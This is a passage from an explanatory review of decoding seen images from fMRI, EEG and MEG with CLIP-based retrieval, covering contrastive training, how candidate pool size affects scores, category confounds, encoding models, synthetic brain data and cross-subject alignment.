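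2. Pass the response through an encoder, which may be a deep network or a plain linear map, to get an embedding of the same length as CLIP's.
3. Run CLIP on every candidate photograph, including the one the person saw.
4. Rank the candidates by cosine similarity to the encoder's output.

CLIP stays frozen. Researchers train only the encoder, using photographs that do not appear among the candidates.

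### The contrastive loss

Ridge regression can serve as the encoder. It pulls each predicted embedding towards the right one and takes no account of the others. Most newer systems use a contrastive loss instead, usually a version called InfoNCE. Take a batch of M responses, with predicted embeddings b₁ to b_M, and the CLIP embeddings c₁ to c_M of the photographs that evoked them. The loss is

L = −(1/M) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(bᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cos(bᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ]

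The fraction in brackets is the right photograph's share of the total score, and the loss is 0 only if that share is 1. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Systems usually average this loss with a second one for the reverse task, matching each photograph to its own response.

The invented similarities from the earlier retrieval example show how this works. The response to the dog had a similarity of 0.50 to the dog photograph, 0.55 to the cat, 0.40 to the horse, 0.15 to the kitchen and 0.10 to the boat. With τ = 0.1, the dog photograph's share is 33% and the loss for this response is 1.12. For the response to the kitchen, the kitchen photograph's share is 95% and the loss is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the response to the dog. About four fifths of the push away from the wrong photographs is away from the cat, and almost none is away from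 the boat.

Ridge regression minimizes squared error, which doesn't specifically reward telling candidates apart. If a noisy response reveals only that the person saw an animal, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is close to the average animal, which doesn't help to rank a dog above a cat. The contrastive loss ignores whatever all the candidates share, so adding 0.1 to every similarity in the dog's row would leave the loss unchanged. It works like a softened retrieval test, with the rest of the batch as the competing candidates.

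The drawback is that a prediction can be closer to the embedding of its own photograph than to that of any other and still be nothing like a real CLIP embedding, much as task loss matching can produce activations that never normally occur in the receiving network. In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) report that an earlier version of their system could not satisfy a contrastive loss and a squared-error loss with the same output, so they gave the new system separate branches, one for retrieval and one to guide an image generator.

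### From BrainCLIP to MindEye2

In *BrainCLIP*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) provide a fairly clean test of how much the loss matters. They used the four people with complete NSD data and trained on 8,859 photographs and 24,980 responses per person. At test time they averaged the responses to each photograph and ranked 982 candidates. Ridge regression put the right photograph first 12.8% of the time and in the top ten 48.6% of the time. A linear map trained with the contrastive loss put it first 27.5% of the time and in the top ten 71.1% of the time. Chance is 0.1% for first place and 1% for the top ten.

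Both encoders were linear, so the gain came mostly from the training objective. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because Liu and colleagues used retrieval scores on the test images to choose which trained models to keep. When they trained on captions as well as photographs, caption retrieval rose from 6.5% to 10.2% but image retrieval fell to 24.6%. A caption omits most of what distinguishes one beach photograph from another, so pulling the predictions towards captions probably discards useful detail.

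MindEye2 reached much higher scores on the same four people. A separate linear map for each person, with a penalty on large weights, turns the voxels into 4,096 numbers. A deeper network shared by everyone then predicts CLIP embeddings for 256 patches of the photograph, instead of a single embedding for the whole image. Scotti and colleagues pretrained the shared network on the other seven NSD participants before adapting it to each person. With all 40 sessions of that person's data, it chose the right photograph from 300 candidates 98.3% of the time. With one session (about an hour of scanning and 750 picture showings), it was right 57.4% of the time.

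Earlier versions of the paper reported different numbers because a transposed similarity table swapped the labels for image retrieval and brain retrieval. The 98.8% they gave for image retrieval is the brain retrieval score. The correction makes a bigger difference to the one-hour figure, previously reported as 79.0%, and to the image retrieval score of the previous system, MindEye1, which drops from 90.0% to 84.1%.

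Two choices account for much of the improvement. In a smaller version trained on ten sessions from one person, replacing the large CLIP model with the older one used in MindEye1 reduced image retrieval from 95.1% to 82.8%. Replacing the linear first step with MindEye1's non-linear one reduced it to 70.6%. The large CLIP model helps because its richer representations make similar photographs easier to tell apart. The linear first step probably helps because a more flexible one can more easily fit the noise in fifteen thousand voxels.

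### The size of the pool

BrainCLIP retrieved images from a set of 982 photographs and MindEye2 from a set of 300, so their scores are not directly comparable. Suppose the right photograph ranks above each wrong one with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Among *N* candidates, it then ranks above all *N* − 1 wrong ones with probability 0.999^(*N* − 1).

| Candidates | Top-1 accuracy | Chance |
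|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 74% | 0.33% |
| 982 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 12,819 | 0.0003% | 0.008% |

Every row uses the same decoder. In the last row, about 13 wrong photographs rank above the right one on average, so the decoder almost never puts the right one first, though it would still put it in the top ten about 18% of the time.

Real results show the same effect in a weaker form. One version of BrainCLIP scored 17.5% with 982 candidates, and *See Through Their Minds* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists the same version at 40.7% with 300. The formula predicts about 59% for the smaller pool. This is too high because the formula assumes that every photograph is equally hard to retrieve, but some remain easy in a large pool and others remain hard in a small one.

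If all the photographs were equally hard to retrieve, MindEye2's accuracy would fall from 98.3% to about 94% with 982 candidates. It would fall less if some were harder than others. Pool size therefore explains only a small part of the gap between MindEye2 and BrainCLIP.

If a study records the rank of the right photograph in the full pool, anyone can calculate the expected accuracy for a smaller pool and compare scores without guessing at the difficulty. For example, suppose the right photograph ranks third out of 982, which counts as a failure. In a random pool of 300 that includes it, it ranks first if neither of the two photographs ahead of it is drawn, which has a probability of (682 ÷ 981) × (681 ÷ 980), or 48%.

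A retrieval score is very hard to interpret without the pool size, which is the number of candidates each brain response is compared with. In *Achieving Fine-Grained Cross-Modal Understanding Through Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Representation Learning*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrieved video segments from fMRI and had the right segment in the top five 50.3% of the time. Their test set has 1,200 samples, but they don't state the pool size. Their weakest baseline scored 5.2% for the top five and 10.7% for the top ten, which is about what guessing would give with 95 candidates. The pool may therefore have been much smaller than 1,200.

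### BRAID-fMRI: one decoder for eight datasets

The systems above were trained only on NSD. In October 2026, Khajehnejad and colleagues presented BRAID-fMRI, a single decoder trained on eight public datasets that other researchers had already reprocessed in a uniform way. Together, the datasets contain 430,007 responses to 162,839 different pictures and videos. The 93 participant entries come from 77 people, because some people took part in more than one study.

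To put all these brains in a common format, the decoder divides each one into 379 regions using a standard atlas. Within each region, it rescales every response to the same average and spread, which removes the region's overall level of activity and keeps the pattern. A small network for each region turns that pattern into 512 numbers, and the decoder adds one learned vector identifying the region and another identifying the participant. A transformer shared by all participants combines the regions and predicts the 512-number CLIP embedding of the picture or, for videos, of the middle frame.

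The loss is the usual contrastive one, except that it counts all responses to the same picture in a batch as correct matches, whether they come from one person or several. Otherwise training would push those responses apart.

Khajehnejad and colleagues compared BRAID-fMRI with two other decoders on eight participants, four from NSD and four from BOLD5000. BRAID-fMRI averaged 35.0% top-10 accuracy, against 27.1% for a decoder modelled on MindEye and 21.1% for ridge regression. It was the most accurate for seven of the eight participants, but for the eighth, from NSD, it scored 10.6% and the MindEye-style decoder scored 21.0%. The MindEye-style decoder predicts a single CLIP embedding and leaves out much of the full MindEye system, so the comparison doesn't show that BRAID-fMRI beats MindEye itself.

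In a wider comparison covering 63 participant entries, BRAID-fMRI averaged 22.2% and ridge regression 13.1%. Some of this advantage looks doubtful. On Generic Object Decoding, BRAID-fMRI scored 48.3% and ridge regression 3.4%, but that dataset has only 50 test pictures, so choosing ten at random would include the right one 20% of the time. Ridge regression must have either been tested on a larger pool or failed systematically. On the Natural Object Dataset (NOD), which has 30 participants, ridge regression did better, at 12.8% against 8.1%.

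The harder test ranked all 12,819 test pictures from seven datasets together. The table compares those results with the score a decoder would get if it knew only which dataset a brain response came from and picked ten of that dataset's pictures at random.

| Dataset | Test pictures | BRAID-fMRI, top-10 among all | Dataset known, picture guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD Moments (videos) | 102 | 38.1% | 9.8% |
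| NSD | 1,000 | 21.7% | 1.0% |
| THINGS | 100 | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Generic Object Decoding | 50 | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| BOLD5000 | 113 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| Deeprecon | 50 | 5.6% | 20.0% |
| NOD | 11,424 | 0.3% | 0.09% |

All seven scores are above the global chance level of 0.08%, but four are below the level expected from guessing at random within the correct dataset. In this test the decoder also receives the participant's identity, which determines the dataset, so those four scores alone are not evidence that it recognised any pictures. The results for the videos and NSD are well above both chance levels. Tests with smaller candidate pools provide better evidence. For BOLD5000, the average across participants was 42.3%, apparently with only that dataset's pictures as candidates, where chance is about 9%.

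Khajehnejad and colleagues also tested whether the decoder recognises only a picture's category. They sorted the pictures into 40 groups by their CLIP embeddings and gradually replaced the wrong candidates with others from the correct picture's group. Accuracy fell only moderately and stayed well above chance even when every candidate came from the same group, so the decoder must be using more than the group. But the groups are broad, and within the marine life group, for example, a decoder might only need to tell a shark from a jellyfish.

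In a further experiment they left out one dataset at a time and removed the lists that identify participants, so the decoder had no information about the new people. Top-10 accuracy on the left-out dataset rose in all seven cases as they added more of the others to the training data. NSD gained most (92.1%), followed by the videos (69.0%), BOLD5000 (60.9%), NOD (32.0%), THINGS (25.3%), Deeprecon (11.7%) and Generic Object Decoding (10.9%). These gains are relative to accuracy with the first training set, so a rise from 2.0% to 3.8% would count as a gain of 90%. The gains don't show how accurate the decoder is on a new dataset. Each added dataset brings both more data and more variety, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

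### Retrieval from EEG and MEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, which fMRI cannot do, but they locate it much less precisely than fMRI does. EEG equipment is much cheaper than an MRI scanner.

The usual pipeline also works for signals that unfold over time, such as EEG, with an encoder designed for them. Human similarity judgements can improve the image embeddings that the encoder learns to predict. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used image models that others had fine-tuned to give similar embeddings to pictures people judge to be alike. They expected these judgements to reflect the same visual processing that shapes the brain signal. They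 trained EEG encoders to predict either the fine-tuned embeddings or the original ones, keeping everything else the same.

The EEG data came from ten people who saw each picture for a tenth of a second. Each person's training set had 16,540 pictures of 1,654 kinds of object. The test set had one picture for each of 200 other kinds, and the researchers averaged the EEG responses to 80 showings of each. With fine-tuning, the best combination of image model and EEG encoder ranked the right picture first 62.5% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the same combination without it. With CLIP as the image model, the scores were 46.1% with fine-tuning and 29.9% without. Fine-tuned models did better with all four EEG encoders and all six image models.

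The kind of human judgement used for fine-tuning seems to matter. Models fine-tuned with the DreamSim method, which uses judgements about appearance and layout, gave the large gains. Two other methods, one based on object categories and one on which parts of a picture people find informative, did about as well as no fine-tuning. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that a picture shown for a tenth of a second leaves mostly an early impression of its shape and colour, which judgements about appearance capture better. For one representative participant, the encoder trained on the fine-tuned embeddings relied more on the first 200 milliseconds of the signal, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

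With MEG recordings from four people, and 12 showings of each test picture averaged, the best average score was 23.2%, against 16.8% for the original model. Individual scores ranged from 14.7% to 36.8%. None of these systems worked well on new people without further training. When the encoder was trained on EEG from nine participants and tested on a tenth, its best accuracy was about 13%, against 0.5% by chance, and fine-tuning reliably improved results for only two of the six image models.

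### What a decoder gains from knowing only the category

If a decoder always recognises a photograph's category but guesses among the candidates in that category, its expected top-1 accuracy is the number of categories divided by the number of candidates. Each photograph in a category of *n* has a 1 in *n* chance of coming first when it is the one seen, so each category contributes one success on average, whatever its size.

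For NSD, the roughly 40 groups of photographs that Shirakawa and colleagues identified can serve as the categories. The count comes from inspecting a two-dimensional plot, but it is good enough for a comparison.

| Method | People | Candidates | Showings averaged per test picture | Top-1 accuracy | Category known, picture guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozcelik and VanRullen (fMRI) | 4 | 300 | up to 3 | 18.8% | 13% |
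| BrainCLIP (fMRI) | 4 | 982 | up to 3 | 27.5% | 4% |
| MindEye2, 1 hour (fMRI) | 4 | 300 | up to 3 | 57.4% | 13% |
| MindEye2, 40 hours (fMRI) | 4 | 300 | up to 3 | 98.3% | 13% |
| Rajabi and colleagues (EEG) | 10 | 200 | 80 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Rajabi and colleagues (MEG) | 4 | 200 | 12 | 23.2% | 100% |

BrainCLIP and MindEye2 clearly pick up more than an image's category. Scotti and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that a decoder must tell apart the 14 photographs of zebras in the test set. A random pool of 300 contains only about four of them, but categories alone still could not produce a score of 98.3%. The evidence is weaker for Ozcelik and VanRullen's method, whose score is not far above what the category alone would give. In the EEG and MEG tests, each candidate is a different kind of object, so knowing the category would be enough for a perfect score. However, the encoder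 never saw those kinds of object in training, so it can't have simply learned to label them.

Tests that compare only two pictures are much easier to pass. Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for this common measure, in which a decoder has to prefer the right picture to one random alternative. With *k* equally common categories, and a probability *q* of choosing correctly between pictures from different categories, the expected accuracy is

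0.5 ÷ *k* + (1 − 1 ÷ *k*) × *q*

The decoder is at chance when both pictures come from the same category. With *q* = 1, its accuracy is 75% for two categories and nearly 99% for 40, although it still cannot tell apart pictures from the same category. *Seeing Without Seeing* raises the same objection to cross-category identification tests in studies of mental imagery.

### Similar photographs in training and testing

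The candidates can resemble the training photographs as well as one another. Shirakawa and colleagues used DreamSim to find the five training photographs most similar to each of a sample of NSD test photographs, and the matches often shared both subject and layout. A decoder still needs the brain data to identify which photograph the person saw, but the overlap makes this easier because the encoder has already learned how the brain responds to something very similar. A high score on NSD therefore doesn't show that the decoder would work for pictures unlike any in its training set.

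To measure this, Shirakawa and colleagues added to the pool the 8,859 training photographs that the first NSD participant had seen. Each predicted embedding had to match its test photograph better than any of these. For the CLIP embeddings predicted by Ozcelik and VanRullen's method, accuracy was nearly 0%.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a decoder that beats each distractor with probability 0.999 would beat all of them only about 0.01% of the time. The training photographs also have an advantage, because ridge regression's predictions are weighted sums of their embeddings. Embeddings from the middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, still did moderately well on the test. The CLIP predictions also failed on whole groups of photographs left out of training, but a control with an equally small training set did much better, so the amount of data was not the cause. The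 problem is therefore partly the choice of embedding and partly the lack of variety in the training photographs.

Shirakawa and colleagues tested only decoders based on ridge regression, but they warn that any method evaluated on NSD alone may have the same weakness. MindEye2, a newer system, clearly distinguishes photographs within a category, as its retrieval score shows, which resolves part of the criticism. The rest remains unresolved, and Scotti and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown MindEye2 to work only on natural scenes like those in NSD. BRAID-fMRI was trained on far more varied data, excluding 1,186 pictures that were too similar to a test picture by the DreamSim measure. Its accuracy is much lower, but it differs in too many other ways to show how much of the gap is due to NSD's overlap.

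*Phantom Evidence* (2026) uses image reconstruction as an example of how generative AI can produce false positives in science, and recommends harder identification tests. A reconstruction that depends on the brain data might identify the right picture among 100 candidates about 90% of the time, while a spurious one would be close to chance (1%). The test separates the two only if the wrong candidates are similar to the right one. With 100 random NSD photographs, a decoder that recovered only the category would be right more than a third of the time.

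### Repetitions, people and model selection

Averaging responses to repeated showings of an image makes the brain data cleaner without changing the decoder. BRAID-fMRI decodes single responses, and its average top-10 accuracy for the usual four NSD participants was 27.6%. BrainCLIP reached 71.1% with averaged responses and about as many candidates. Ridge regression also did better in the BrainCLIP study, with 48.6% against 15.0% in the BRAID-fMRI study. The two studies prepared the brain data differently and targeted different versions of CLIP, but averaging probably explains a good part of the gap. EEG accuracy must depend even more on averaging, because the test averages 80 showings of each image, which would be impractical with a brain-computer interface.

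The choice of participants can also raise an average. NSD's eight participants are already a select group, and most papers report only on the four who finished every session. Reporting only those four hardly mattered in BRAID-fMRI's results, where they averaged 27.6% and all eight averaged 27.3%. But individual scores ranged from 10.6% to 35.9%, so one unusual participant can shift a four-person average a lot.

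Researchers sometimes use the test data to decide when to stop training or which model to keep. Khajehnejad and colleagues did this with BRAID-fMRI and measured the effect. The version they selected had a top-10 accuracy 1.6 percentage points higher than the final version when all 12,819 pictures were candidates, and 0.1 points higher when the candidates were each participant's own test pictures. The effect was small with thousands of test pictures, but it could be larger with 50 or 200, because a model is more likely to score well by chance on a small test set.

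## Can brain activity be retrieved or predicted from an image?

Retrieval can also start from a photograph and find the matching brain activity. Brain retrieval ranks responses that a scanner has already recorded, so the correct response has to be among them. An encoding model instead predicts the response in each voxel, even for a photograph the person has never seen.

### Ranking recorded responses

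Scotti and colleagues measured brain retrieval for MindEye2 by comparing the CLIP embedding of each test photograph with the encoder's outputs for the brain response to that photograph and 299 other responses chosen at random. They averaged top-1 accuracy over 30 random draws. Chance is 0.33%.

The table shows top-1 accuracy in both directions for systems tested on NSD with 300 candidates. Mind Reader is an early system by Lin, Sprague and Singh (2022). STTM, from Liu and colleagues' *See Through Their Minds*, has a small input network for each person and shares the rest of the model across people. For the last row, Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on brain data alone, froze it, and fitted MindEye2's output stage to its embeddings, as described in *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*.

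| System | Image retrieval | Brain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mind Reader (one person) | 11.0% | 49.0% |
| Ozcelik and VanRullen | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| MindEye1 | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| STTM | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| MindEye2, 1 hour | 57.4% | 79.0% |
| MindEye2, 40 hours | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Jassim and colleagues | 97.2% | 97.3% |

Brain retrieval has the higher score in every row, often by a wide margin. Jassim and colleagues quote MindEye2's scores in the reversed order that Scotti and colleagues have since corrected. Jassim and colleagues' own two scores may therefore be swapped too, but they differ by only 0.1 points.

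An invented example shows how the same similarities can produce such different scores.

| Response to | Beach | Dog | Pizza | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pizza | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Train | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The highest value in every row is in the beach column, so image retrieval scores 25%. The highest value in each column belongs to the matching response, so brain retrieval scores 100%. The beach photograph is a hub, meaning an item that is the nearest neighbour of many queries. Subtracting 0.2 from every entry in its column would raise image retrieval to 100% without changing brain retrieval, because the order within the column would stay the same. A response that was too similar to every photograph would lower brain retrieval but not image retrieval.

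Noisy brain data probably turns some photographs into hubs. A decoder with high uncertainty predicts something closer to the average photograph, so photographs near the average end up close to almost every prediction. This would explain why brain retrieval has the higher scores, but only a direct count of hubs could confirm the explanation.

Training can also favour one direction. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first MindEye system, compared a contrastive loss that works in one direction with one that works in both. The one-sided loss gave 23.7% for image retrieval and 78.4% for brain retrieval, and the two-sided loss gave 83.7% and 79.1%. The usual one-sided loss ranks photographs for each response, so it should help image retrieval instead. The labels in this paper may be swapped too, since the later correction reversed the same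 system's scores, but either way the one-sided loss did badly in one direction.

### Predicting the response

An encoding model predicts brain activity from features of a stimulus, as Ferrante (2024) explains in *Multimodal brain decoding through deep learning*. The most common kind uses ridge regression to predict voxel activity from a neural network's embeddings.

1. Run each training photograph through a frozen network, such as CLIP, and put the embeddings in the rows of a table X.
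2. For one voxel, list its responses to the same photographs in a column *y*.
3. Fit the voxel's weights by ridge regression from X to *y*, one for each number in the embedding. Choose the penalty α by testing several values on photographs left out of the fit.
4. Repeat for every voxel.
5. For a new photograph, multiply its embedding by each voxel's weights and add up the results to get the predicted responses.
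6. Compare the predictions with the recorded responses to test photographs.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much of the photograph is a face and one for how much is greenery. Three training photographs have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a voxel's responses to them are 2, 0 and 2. Without a penalty, the weights are (2, 0), which describe a voxel that responds to faces and ignores greenery. With α = 1, they are (1.25, 0.25), because three photographs are too few to outweigh the penalty. With thousands of similar photographs, the weights would be close to (2, 0).

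Predicting brain activity from an image is an easier fitting problem than decoding. An NSD participant has about 9,000 training photographs, far more than the 512 numbers in a small CLIP embedding, and the embeddings contain no measurement noise. Only the voxel responses being predicted are noisy, and that noise tends to average out over many photographs. A decoder takes the noisy voxel responses as input, and there are more voxels than training photographs.

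To judge the result fairly, researchers divide the share of a voxel's variance that the model explains by the noise ceiling, which is the largest share any model could predict from the photograph. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between predictions and recordings means that the model explains 25% of the variance. If the ceiling is 36%, the model has captured 69% of the predictable variance. St-Yves and colleagues' best networks reached 37% to 78% in V1 to V4. Many newer papers report only the raw correlation, which makes their models' accuracy hard to compare.

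### Identifying a photograph from its predicted activity

An encoding model can also be used to identify which picture a person saw. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (2008), Kay, Naselaris and colleagues modelled how each voxel in the early visual areas responds to detail at different positions, orientations and scales. They then predicted the pattern of activity that each of 120 photographs not used to fit the model should evoke. For each recorded response, they chose the photograph whose predicted pattern matched it best. They identified 92% of the photographs correctly for one person and 72% for the other, against a chance level of 0.8%.

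This is image retrieval, but the comparison takes place among voxels instead of in a model's latent space. Ferrante describes how the same idea extends to reconstruction through Bayes' rule:

p(photograph | response) ∝ p(response | photograph) × p(photograph)

The encoding model supplies the first factor on the right, and an image generator can supply the second, which is high for pictures that look like real photographs. The best reconstruction is the picture for which the product of these two factors is highest. Scoring every possible picture is impossible, so a system has to search a limited set of candidates.

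### One photograph, many responses

A person's brain response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next. Jassim and colleagues tested how well repeated responses agree by taking one person's response to a photograph and searching for the same person's response to another showing of it, among 1,000 photographs. The correct response ranked first 1% of the time with raw data from the whole cortex and 9% of the time with visual areas alone, compared with 0.1% by chance. After they trained their encoder to predict the embedding of one showing from another, the scores rose to 39% and 63%. Much of the difference between showings is therefore noise that a good encoder can learn to filter out.

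Some of the variation in brain responses to the same image reflects what the person is doing. Scotti and colleagues note that people can make a decoder fail by moving their heads slightly or thinking about something unrelated. A model that receives only the image cannot predict these changes, so at best it can predict the average response or a realistic range of responses.

In *SynBrain*, Mai, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to predict fMRI responses from an image. They first train a network to compress each fMRI response into a probability distribution over a latent space and to rebuild the response from a sample. A contrastive loss keeps this latent space close to CLIP's. A second network then learns to map a photograph's CLIP embedding to a point in the latent space, which the first network's decoder converts into synthetic fMRI. The researchers acknowledge that the system cannot account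 for shifts in attention or for chemical signals that change how the brain responds.

With full training data, SynBrain's predictions had an average correlation of 0.69 with single recorded responses, compared with 0.35 for MindSimulator, an earlier generator. That is surprisingly high, because even a perfect model of a typical visual voxel in NSD could reach only about 0.40 on single showings. The score is probably so high because the correlation is computed across all the voxels in one response, not across photographs for one voxel. If so, a model can get much of its score by learning which voxels usually respond strongly, whatever the picture.

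The synthetic responses were also easier than real ones to match to their photographs, with a top-1 accuracy of 92.5% against 84.8%. Mai, Wu and colleagues suggest that the system extracts the parts of the signal that carry meaning. But each synthetic response is generated from the photograph's own CLIP embedding, and the test converts it back to CLIP's space, so accuracy may be high only because little information was lost in the two conversions.

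### Training decoders on synthetic responses

Brain scanning is slow and expensive, so an encoding model that predicts responses well enough could provide extra training data for decoders. Mai, Wu and colleagues tested this using one hour of real data from NSD's first participant. They adapted a version of SynBrain trained on another person, generated responses to further photographs, and trained MindEye2 on the real and synthetic data together. In a two-way comparison using CLIP, the reconstructions matched the right photograph 80.8% of the time without synthetic data, 84.7% with equal amounts of synthetic and real data, and 84.0% with four times as much synthetic data as real data.

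Adding synthetic data had a mixed effect on retrieval. Accuracy in one direction rose from 77.6% to 82.0% with an equal amount of synthetic data, then fell to 77.7% with four times as much. Accuracy in the other direction fell steadily, from 94.0% to 79.4%. The paper labels the falling score as image retrieval, but it is probably brain retrieval, since MindEye2 is better at that when it has only an hour of data. The paper probably took its labels from MindEye2's old tables, which had the two reversed.

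A harder test is whether synthetic data can teach a decoder about things missing from a person's scans. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) removed every photograph containing a given kind of object, such as an animal, from one person's training data, then tested decoders on photographs containing it. They repeated this for 12 kinds of object and four people. An automatic detector checked how often the reconstruction included the right object. Brain-IT is a recent decoder that trains on several people together.

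| Decoder | Nothing removed | Concept removed | Concept removed, synthetic data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozcelik and VanRullen | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
| MindEye2 | 0.443 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Brain-IT | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.386 |

When objects were missing from its training data, MindEye2 kept only 22% of its score, even though the other people in its pretraining data had seen those objects. Kim and colleagues tested an encoding model with the same objects missing from its training. When a version of MindEye2 with full training data decoded the predicted responses, the encoding model kept 87% of its score. The percentages come from different pipelines, so they do not prove that encoding is inherently more robust, but the synthetic data helped all three decoders.

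The encoding model was fitted to the same scans as the decoders, so the extra information it provides must come from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues trace much of it to the pretrained vision model at the encoding model's input. The vision model gives zebras a sensible embedding, so weights learned from other photographs can predict a plausible brain response to them. A decoder's pretrained parts are at its output, and it must learn which brain patterns should lead to a zebra without any examples. The synthetic pairs supply those examples. A ridge regression decoder predicts a weighted sum of its training embeddings, so the pairs also add zebra embeddings to that sum.

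The controls support this explanation. For the first participant, correctly paired synthetic responses closed 64% of the gap between a decoder that lacked the concept and one with real data for it. The same number of synthetic responses to unrelated photographs closed 2%, and photographs of the missing objects paired with the wrong responses closed 12%. A plain ridge regression on frozen DINOv2 embeddings produced useful data, while a network with random weights produced almost none. SynBrain's data gave little benefit on this test, so a more elaborate generator doesn't necessarily produce better training data.

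Synthetic data also helped when no objects were missing from the training data. Kim and colleagues gave the decoders between 225 and 9,000 real photographs with measured responses, plus three synthetic responses for each real photograph. This typically improved decoding as much as having 1.9 to 2.4 times as many real photographs, depending on the decoder. When objects were missing, real responses to them still worked better than synthetic ones.

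### Decoders trained without any real responses

In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a decoder could learn from synthetic data alone, which they generated with TRIBE v2, an encoding model from Meta. The model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people who watched videos, listened to sound or processed language. It was not trained on NSD, the smaller dataset BOLD5000 or still images, so they presented each photograph as a motionless three-second video. TRIBE v2 predicts the response of an average person and was not adjusted to individuals.

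Ridge regression and a deep network were trained as decoders only on synthetic data from an average brain, then tested on real responses. On NSD, ridge regression performed at chance and the deep network above it. On BOLD5000, both performed above chance, though ridge regression only slightly. The synthetic data therefore contains some usable information about what a particular person saw, but far less than that person's own data.

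When real data were scarce, adding synthetic responses improved top-10 retrieval by up to 68% compared with the real data alone. On BOLD5000, a ridge decoder trained on synthetic data plus 30% of the real data, about four hours of scanning, matched one trained on all 13.3 hours of real data alone. On NSD, it needed 70% of the real data to match. Deep decoders gained less. Shuffling the synthetic responses between photographs gave worse results, so the gain depended on matching each response to its picture. Too much synthetic data reduced accuracy, and the best amount varied with the dataset and the decoder, so Benchetrit and colleagues recommend choosing it on validation data each time.

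### Accurate voxels, wrong picture

A model can predict voxels accurately and still fail to identify the picture. Suppose a voxel responds to four photographs as follows.

| | Dog | Cat | Train | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.97, and the model explains 94% of the variance. But it makes the same prediction for the dog and the cat, and for the train and the boat, so it can identify a photograph only half the time. Adding more voxels wouldn't help if they all behaved this way. Conversely, a model that explains little of the variance in any one voxel can still identify photographs well if thousands of voxels each contribute a small amount of independent evidence.

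Scotti and colleagues passed reconstructed images through an encoding model and correlated the predicted activity with the person's recorded activity. For visual cortex as a whole, MindEye2's images scored 0.373 and those of Ozcelik and VanRullen scored 0.381, so this measure, which is based on voxel prediction, showed almost none of MindEye2's large lead in image retrieval. The comparison isn't exact, because MindEye2 uses a separate branch for retrieval from the one that guides its image generator.

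Results for synthetic data support the same conclusion. In SynBrain, replacing the probability distribution with a single fixed point lowered the first participant's voxel correlation only slightly, from 0.715 to 0.687, but retrieval from the synthetic responses fell from 99.3% to 88.4%.

Kim and colleagues found the clearest difference between voxel correlation and usefulness for decoding when they varied how they trained the encoding model. They gave its synthetic data to a new decoder and measured how often the missing objects appeared in the reconstructions. Pretraining the encoding model on data from other people who had not seen those objects raised its voxel correlation by 0.060, but the decoder's score rose only from 0.218 to 0.229. Including the objects in the other people's data raised the correlation by only another 0.007, but the decoder's score rose to 0.279. Across different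 designs of encoding model, voxel correlation did not rank the designs by how much their data helped a decoder. Testing whether the predictions could distinguish photographs within the missing category did rank them correctly, although Kim and colleagues consider this finding exploratory.

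## Can alignment carry over between people, even without shared images?

Nearly every high score so far came from a decoder trained on many hours of scans from the person it was tested on. MindEye2 can also learn from other people's scans, but it is much less accurate with one hour of a new person's data than with 40. A reliable way to translate one person's responses into another's would let researchers pool scans from different people, and perhaps run an existing decoder on someone new.

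### Why a decoder for one brain fails on another

Two people's fMRI responses are lists of different lengths with no agreed order, so a decoder fitted to one person cannot be applied directly to another. Anatomical alignment solves the mismatch in length and order by putting everyone's responses on the same grid. *Through their eyes* (Ferrante, Boccato et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which software moves and scales each person's brain image to fit a standard brain, then warps it until the main structures match.

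The grid lines up folds, but the fine patterns of activity within a fold still differ. According to *Hyperalignment*, a 2020 review, the layout that encodes the same information varies considerably from one brain to another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015) measured this in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, using scans of 16 people who watched an episode of the TV series *Sherlock*. They split the people into two groups, averaged the anatomically aligned activity within each, and correlated the two averages across the voxels of one region at every moment of the episode. The mean correlation was 0.26, and blurring the scans raised it. Blurring helps if brains share the broad pattern but differ in the detail, and a decoder probably needs that detail to tell one beach photograph from another.

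### Learning the correspondence from a shared film

If two people watch the same film, each moment supplies an anchor for aligning their brain responses. In *A common, high-dimensional model of the representational space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) used such anchors for a method they called hyperalignment. It treats each response as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, and assumes that two people's spaces differ mainly by a rotation. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the steps, which apply Procrustes analysis repeatedly.

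1. Take one person's responses to the film as the reference.
2. Rotate a second person's responses to fit the reference, and average the two.
3. Rotate a third person's responses to fit this average, update the average, and continue through the whole group.
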